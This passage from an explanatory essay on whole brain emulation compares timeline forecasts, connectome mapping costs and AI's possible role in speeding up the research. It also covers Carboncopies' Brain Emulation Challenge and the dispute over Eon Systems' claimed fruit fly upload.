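Koene's claim about preservation is true of the brain's visible structure, but it is less clear that this structure is enough to recover memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a brain perfectly preserved by this method would retain enough information to decode even some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so many respondents were fairly confident but disagreed with one another. The median estimate that an emulation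 would reproduce the animal's memory-related behaviour was 40% if researchers had only the preserved brain and general recordings from its species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from that animal. That difference supports Koene's long-standing argument for recording from the living brain, at least as a matter of expert opinion.

### Koene's range and other forecasts

Koene wrote in the same essay that when people ask him for a timeline, he often says he would be "extremely surprised" by WBE within 20 years and "equally astonished" if it did not happen within 100. He said this assumes that infrastructure, economy and science continue as they have. Counting from 2019, his range runs from about 2039 to 2119. He gave no probabilities and no most likely year.

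He does not appear to have published a new range since. In May 2023 he spoke at a workshop near Oxford on how to shorten the wait. He proposed better metrics, limits on how errors accumulate, and practice on simulated tissue before real tissue, but the summary in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) contains no date. In its December newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation wrote that the question was now "how quickly" researchers could find methods that work. This statement is more confident in tone than Koene was in 2019, but it does not revise his estimate.

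Others have been more specific, in the 2008 report, the 2024 survey, Sandberg's forecasting model (*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, 2014), and a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle.

| Estimate | Made in | Human emulation | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Before mid-century, if level 5 is detailed enough | Simple mammals one to two decades earlier |
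| Sandberg | 2014 | Even odds by 2064, if it ever happens | None given |
| Koene | 2019 | About 2039 to 2119 | None given |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Median 2125 | *C. elegans* 2045, mouse 2065 |
| Allen Institute | 2026 | "Likely a few decades away" | Fruit fly and zebrafish in three to eight years |

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 date estimates when the necessary computing power would become affordable. For a level 5 model, which includes the electrical behaviour inside each cell, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, ten thousand time steps a second and about a thousand operations per compartment at each step, or 10²² operations a second in total. They then calculated when a million dollars would buy that much. If computing per dollar kept growing at the pace of ordinary computers, tenfold every 6.4 years, the answer was 2068. At the pace of supercomputers, tenfold every 3.7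 years, their table gives 2033, although the formula in their appendix gives about 2041. A billion-dollar project could manage it by about 2049 even at the slower pace. These dates don't include the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a model.

Sandberg's 2014 model does include it. The program randomly draws a required level of detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future path for computer prices. It also draws a date within 30 years for serious work on scanning to start, about a decade for that work to succeed, and a much more uncertain period for the neuroscience. WBE arrives when the last of the three (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready. Over 100,000 runs, half the successful ones reached WBE before 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. In a fifth of all runs computers never became fast enough, so only about 40% of all runs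 had succeeded by 2064.

Those results vary considerably with the inputs. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, the median for successful runs was 2059, but just over half the runs never succeeded. He warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Later accounts tend to omit that warning. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes the 50% chance by 2064 to the 2008 report, which contains no such figure.

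Sandberg's model gives only a 2.4% chance of success before 2040, which closely matches Koene's "extremely surprised". The agreement is weak confirmation, since the two men had attended the same workshop and started from similar assumptions. The neuroscientists in the survey were much more pessimistic. Their median date for a human emulation falls after the end of Koene's range, and they gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. The median is approximate because the survey offered 2095, 2125 and 2150 as consecutive options. Response rates were also low, at 12% among memory specialists and 7% among people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference.

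The survey and the Allen Institute's article are harder to reconcile on small animals. The survey's median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm with 302 neurons in 2045, while the article reports that scientists expect full emulations of a fly with about 140,000 neurons between roughly 2029 and 2034. The gap may be partly due to who was answering, since the article presents the findings of people who work on brain emulation. It is probably also partly due to how the word "emulation" is used. Under the survey's definition, an emulation's behaviour must be indistinguishable from the original animal's, and a team could easily announce an emulated fly that fails this test.

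Views varied most at the 2023 Foresight workshop, where several participants were thinking about AI. Robert McIntyre, whose company Nectome works on brain preservation, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He thought scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Robin Hanson said an age of brain emulations could begin in the next century.

### The fruit fly map

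For Part 2, Koene asked the experts to imagine that it was 2030 and that laboratories could preserve whole brains, scan them at reasonable cost and automatically convert the images into maps. "Perhaps these are Drosophila [fruit fly] brains", he wrote, and he wondered in passing whether the right year was 2040.

The map came early, in 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons. A second map, released in October 2025, covers about 166,700 neurons in a male's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Koene's optimism about electron microscopy was therefore justified, and if anything he was too cautious. His other conditions are only partly met. Mapping the female brain, which is about the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community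 of volunteer and professional proofreaders six years, even with the help of AI, according to MIT's McGovern Institute.

Moving the date for a human brain forward by the same six years would be a mistake, because a human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. That ratio understates the difficulty, since microscopes have to image volume and neurons are less densely packed in mammals' brains. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but E11 Bio (2024), which develops brain-mapping technology, puts its brain at about 6,500 times the size. The largest piece of human brain reconstructed at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre. That is 0.00007% of the whole, according to *Research Report* (2025), the online version of the 2025 survey of the field.

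Cost is the more immediate obstacle. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping one mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading the software's tracing of each neuron by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At the same price per neuron, proofreading a human connectome would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion. McIntyre's $100 million for a human scan is less than the estimate for imaging a mouse brain, so his schedule depends on a far cheaper method than the one that produced the fly maps.

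The fly maps are progress on the part of the problem that Koene had already classed as engineering. He told the experts in 2019 that such maps "are not working models". Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans* 40 years ago and still have no validated emulation of it. Researchers have begun to run models based on the fly's wiring, but the map does not show how long it will take to get those models right.

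### How AI could change the timetable

AI could bring the date forward most directly by doing the proofreading. Human proofreaders mainly correct mistakes made by the software that traces cells, and E11 Bio estimates that their work makes up more than 95% of the cost of a connectome. If the software needed a hundredth as much correction, a mouse connectome would cost $70 million to $210 million, but a human one would still cost about $90 billion to $260 billion, excluding imaging.

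AI might also help with the scientific part. At the Foresight workshop, David Dalrymple of Oxford University outlined a plan for uploading that assumed advanced AI was ten years away. Laboratories would image preserved tissue with fluorescent labels for the receptors at synapses, and AI would estimate the parameters that the images do not show. Experimenters would then check the estimates against slices of living human brain and lab-grown tissue. Nobody has shown that this works, but if it does, it would reduce the need for the whole-brain recordings that Koene considers essential.

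Most of the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect WBE soon, and some thought it would come only after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. They pointed to the disappointing record of earlier projects such as Europe's Human Brain Project, but they also thought AI could speed things up. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. Koene's range assumes that science continues as it has, and if those forecasts are even roughly right, that assumption will fail before the range begins. The survey's median of 2125 would also be doubtful, since few respondents in 2024 probably assumed that AI would do much of the research.

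This makes an earlier date more likely, but there is no good way to say by how much. AI can read images and search for models faster than any laboratory could, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has taken, and no existing method records the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. How far the date moves will depend largely on how much of a neuron's behaviour AI can infer from its structure.

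## From collecting brain data to testing brain models, 2022 to 2026

Anyone who infers a neuron's behaviour from its structure, with or without AI, needs a way to check the result. In its December 2025 newsletter, Carboncopies wrote that the bottleneck for WBE "is no longer data collection alone" but also how to build working models from the data and validate them, which nobody has yet done for any brain.

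### Data or validation

Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and their co-authors identify a different obstacle, a lack of data. Their *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes existing models as "severely data-constrained". Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*. Such recordings often take only 1 to 30 measurements a second, too few to catch individual spikes, and last minutes to hours while the animal's head is held still. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

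Mapping has improved much faster. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The summary projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Carboncopies accepts that detailed recordings from living brains are still hard to get. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's three main challenges. They also suggest that funders pay for a "Kaggle for Brain Emulation", named after the website that hosts data-analysis competitions. Carboncopies is building something close to this.

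Carboncopies differs from Zanichelli and colleagues mainly over what to do first. Zanichelli and colleagues want laboratories to record, stimulate and map the same individual worms, fish and flies. They estimate that emulating a brain of under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Carboncopies wants to test reconstruction methods on artificial tissue before applying them to real data.

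Artificial tissue can help to show which measurements a reconstruction needs. An experimenter can withhold one kind of data at a time and see when the reconstruction fails. This is hard to do with a real brain, because nobody knows what the correct reconstruction is. Such tests could save laboratories a lot of money, provided the artificial neurons vary in the ways that real ones do. The tests can't replace missing measurements, because when several models fit the data equally well, even the best method can't determine which one is right.

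### The Brain Emulation Challenge

Carboncopies' main research project is a planned competition called the Brain Emulation Challenge. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* compares it to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures whose annual contest helped researchers to improve computer vision. People could label ImageNet's pictures by looking at them. Nobody can do that for a brain, so Carboncopies makes its own tissue with a software platform called BrainGenix. Carboncopies (2024) and the 2025 newsletter describe the process:

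1. An extended version of NETMORPH grows the neurons and marks the places where synapses could form.
2. BrainGenix selects and tunes synapses so that the circuit performs a hidden function, such as recalling a whole pattern from part of it. It does this partly with learning rules that change a synapse according to the timing of spikes.
3. The software simulates the measurements a laboratory would make: electron microscope images, calcium imaging and electrode recordings, with adjustable noise.
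4. Entrants receive the data but not the circuit. They submit a working model and an account of how they derived it.
5. Carboncopies compares the model with the original and sends back a score and a list of errors.

Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* gives most weight to behaviour (whether the submitted model performs the hidden function), followed by structure and dynamics. Carboncopies' *BrainGenix-EVM* lists the planned measures, including the number of changes needed to turn one system's wiring diagram into the other's and the correlation between their firing patterns. It warns that some of these measures may not work yet.

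A practice circuit of seven neurons shows why behaviour alone isn't enough. It computes XOR, so it fires when exactly one of its two inputs is active. A test can cover all four combinations of inputs, but many different circuits compute XOR, so an entrant could get a perfect score for behaviour with the wrong circuit.

The first two levels are very simple. In Carboncopies' *Challenge Level 1*, each neuron is a cell body with a single length of axon, and synapses attach directly to the next cell body. *Challenge Level 2* adds branching fibres made of straight segments. Both levels have very few neurons, of two easily distinguished types, with at most one synapse between any pair and empty space around them. The Level 2 sample measures 150 × 150 × 40 micrometres, about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and fills 81,000 images.

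The Challenge does not appear to have launched. Carboncopies said in mid-2024 that it was "a few months shy of a proper launch" and in December 2025 that the launch was approaching. The Level 1 page still marks the data as "Not Yet Available", and the Level 2 download links are disabled, although Carboncopies has published the code under an open licence. There are no scores to judge the Challenge by. The main technical results so far concern speed. Thomas Liao, Carboncopies' software lead, found in his undergraduate thesis that graphics processors could produce large simulated images two to three times as fast as ordinary processors. That will help to generate data sets, but it does not show whether anyone can reconstruct a circuit from them.

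Carboncopies acknowledges that success on synthetic tissue does not guarantee success on real tissue. It says some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are "almost certain" to be wrong or incomplete, and suggests that entrants think of the tissue as coming from a newly discovered species.

The early levels would be most useful for ruling methods out. A method that cannot recover a circuit of two cell types from clean images will probably not work on a real brain, but one that succeeds might only have learned the regularities of NETMORPH's growth rules.

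### Two fly models and the inverse problem

Carboncopies presented the Challenge at an online workshop, which World Wide's *Brain Emulation Challenge Workshop* (2025) dates to 21 February 2025. Two of the speakers, Philip Shiu and Janne Lappalainen, had recently published models based on the fruit fly's wiring, using different methods to supply the parameters that a wiring map leaves out.

Shiu's model represents more than 125,000 neurons as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Each unit adds up its inputs, the total leaks away over time, and the unit fires if the total reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how few parameters Shiu's team had to fit. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, and the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

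wᵢⱼ = c × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and c is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team set by trial and error. The researchers activated the model's taste and touch neurons to predict which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed predictions of this kind. This is impressive for a model with one fitted constant, and it is good evidence that wiring carries much of the information behind these simple responses.

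Lappalainen's model covers 64 cell types and more than 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. His team trained it to detect motion in video clips, without recordings of neural activity. It still reproduced findings from more than 25 experimental studies, including that certain cells respond most strongly to movement in one direction. Because the team built the model from a template of a circuit that repeats many times across the fly's visual system, it is by Koene's definition a simulation of a typical circuit rather than an emulation of a particular one.

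Konrad Kording argued at the workshop that inferring function from data is fundamentally hard, especially at scale, and suggested that researchers may need new molecular measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues also think that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, and recommend experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off.

In its summary of the workshop, Carboncopies wrote that participants broadly agreed that data availability was no longer the bottleneck. That is hard to reconcile with Kording's talk. The fly models don't refute his argument, because biologists already knew a good deal about what the circuits for feeding, grooming and motion detection do. Shiu and Lappalainen could check their models against that knowledge, but nothing comparable exists for most of a mammal's brain.

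### Why one accuracy score is not enough

In a March 2025 paper that also serves as the roadmap's article on fidelity, Linssen and Koene discuss how to judge a finished human emulation. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics correspond to those of the original person.

They argue that no single number can capture this because an emulation depends on many design choices that affect different things. If the software that traces neurons misses some synapses, the emulation may lose memories. If the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons fire together when they shouldn't, but halving the step typically doubles the computation required. Small errors of different kinds can also add up to large ones. Two organisations with the same budget could reasonably choose different models, and an average score would not show what each had given up.

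Linssen and Koene therefore propose two groups of tests. One compares the networks' activity: how often neurons fire, the intervals between spikes, correlations and synchrony between neurons, repeating patterns, and responses to stimulation. The other compares what the person and the emulation can do. It includes questions about personal memories, tests of professional skill, and standard psychological tests, such as matching a figure to one seen earlier or naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

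The aim is for the emulation to match the original person, not to score high. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too, and an emulation with a much better memory would be less faithful. The authors also suggest testing immediately after the procedure, since life as an upload would probably change someone's personality.

They do not say which tests are essential or what scores would be good enough, and they acknowledge that no standard set exists. They think even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. Most of the behavioural tests they describe are designed for people and are little help in judging an emulated fly.

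### The Eon Systems fly

A year later, the San Francisco company Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a fly. In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. On 8 March the chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

Andregg said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the FlyWire wiring map, synapse counts, data on which neurons excite and which inhibit, and Shiu's simple neuron model. He did not say which behaviours the company had counted or what it had compared them with. An Eon announcement, reposted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives a figure of 95% for how well Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour. The 91% may be a similar figure for the brain model's predictions,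 but without a published method nobody can tell. The figure certainly does not mean that the virtual fly does 91% of what a real fly does, since it has only a handful of behaviours.

Two days later the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which does not repeat the figure. It describes a loop that runs every 15 milliseconds:

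1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or contact with sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. Shiu's model computes how activity spreads through the brain.
3. The software reads a few output neurons, mostly "descending" neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. One sets forward speed, two control steering, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
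4. Controllers in the virtual body turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Carboncopies responded with Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, which makes three main objections.

First, Eon used an existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly, with controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate a fly's gait. Those controllers produced the walking, and the brain model only signaled when to start and which way to turn. EPFL, the Swiss university where researchers developed NeuroMechFly, describes the body model as simulating how a fly navigates in response to sights, smells and obstacles. A viewer therefore cannot tell from the video how much the brain model's wiring contributed.

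The second is that the virtual world gave the fly few choices. It met dust, then food, and at each point there may have been only one sensible thing to do. Carboncopies argues that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour if it passed through the same body. It illustrates this with a diagram rather than an experiment, but Eon could easily test it by shuffling the connections in the brain model and checking whether the fly still finds food and grooms at the right times. If it does, the wiring contributes very little to the behaviour.

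The third objection is that Eon did not check whether activity inside the model resembles activity in a real fly's brain. The video makes this easy to miss because it shows a brain lighting up beside the moving fly. That display came from Lappalainen's visual model, and Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

Eon concedes much of this in its technical account. The company says it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the result does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. It defends the shortcut by comparing the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence of the model as a research tool, but it doesn't support calling the fly an upload, because an upload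 is supposed to copy the mechanisms that the shortcut leaves out.

Andregg later told *The Verge* that he does not think of uploading as all or nothing. But if any model that uses a wiring map of a real brain counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model already was one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body.

Other specialists mostly sided with Carboncopies. Kenneth Hayworth called the video misleading, though his foundation works closely with Carboncopies. Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked at later demonstrations in which enthusiasts had virtual flies play video games. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact wiring map is still a research problem. He thinks newer maps that include the nerve cord could help a lot because they show how signals from the brain reach the body.

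### Whether a model could fail Carboncopies' tests

Carboncopies was right to reject the word "upload", but its criteria for an emulation are loose. Its definition covers only the "relevant" behaviours and requires internal dynamics only "at some level of detail", so almost any model can fit if someone chooses the behaviours and the level of detail leniently enough.

In its reply to Eon, Carboncopies acknowledges that no agreed list of success criteria exists and asks three more specific questions. One is whether the model has the same internal compass as a real fly, a ring of neurons in which the active spot moves as the fly turns. A model could clearly fail that test, although Carboncopies does not say how closely the movement has to match. Another question is whether the model's behaviour changes with its internal state, as a fly's does. By Eon's own account, its fly fails this test because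 the model largely leaves out hunger, arousal and learning.

The last question is whether the model carries an individual's "specific memories or synaptic weights". The answer is unclear even for Eon's fly model. Nobody has shown that it remembers anything, but its connection strengths come from synapse counts in one particular fly.

Carboncopies also says that a good emulation's neurons should fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's. Nobody can apply that standard to a whole brain yet, because nobody has recorded nearly all of a fly's neurons at once. The shortage of data that Zanichelli and colleagues describe therefore also limits how models can be validated.

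Carboncopies' priorities are also inconsistent. It scores behaviour first in the Challenge but told Eon that internal dynamics can matter more than behaviour. The difference is partly justified because a test can cover every input to a small circuit but not every situation a fly might meet. Entrants would still need to know how much each part of the score counts.

Zanichelli and colleagues give a more definite checklist for what they call a "minimal brain emulation". It must include nearly all the brain's neurons, accurate wiring and a variety of cell types. Its neurons must be at least as detailed as those in Shiu's model, and it must simulate activity on the timescale of spikes. Shiu's model meets most of these conditions but probably fails on cell types, because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Shiu co-wrote the checklist and owns shares in Eon, but the list does not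 simply favour his own model. The checklist only specifies a model's ingredients, and the authors say that meeting it does not make an emulation accurate.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging a brain model's accuracy against the differences between individual brains. A model of a typical fly would pass if it differed from real flies no more than they differ from one another.

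That is too lenient for uploading, because a stranger's brain would also pass. An emulation of one individual should resemble the original more closely than any other member of the species does, and ideally about as closely as the original resembles itself when tested twice. Carboncopies could already apply this stricter rule to its synthetic brains, because it can rerun the original circuit repeatedly with fresh noise and measure how much the results vary. Its pages on the Challenge do not yet give pass marks.
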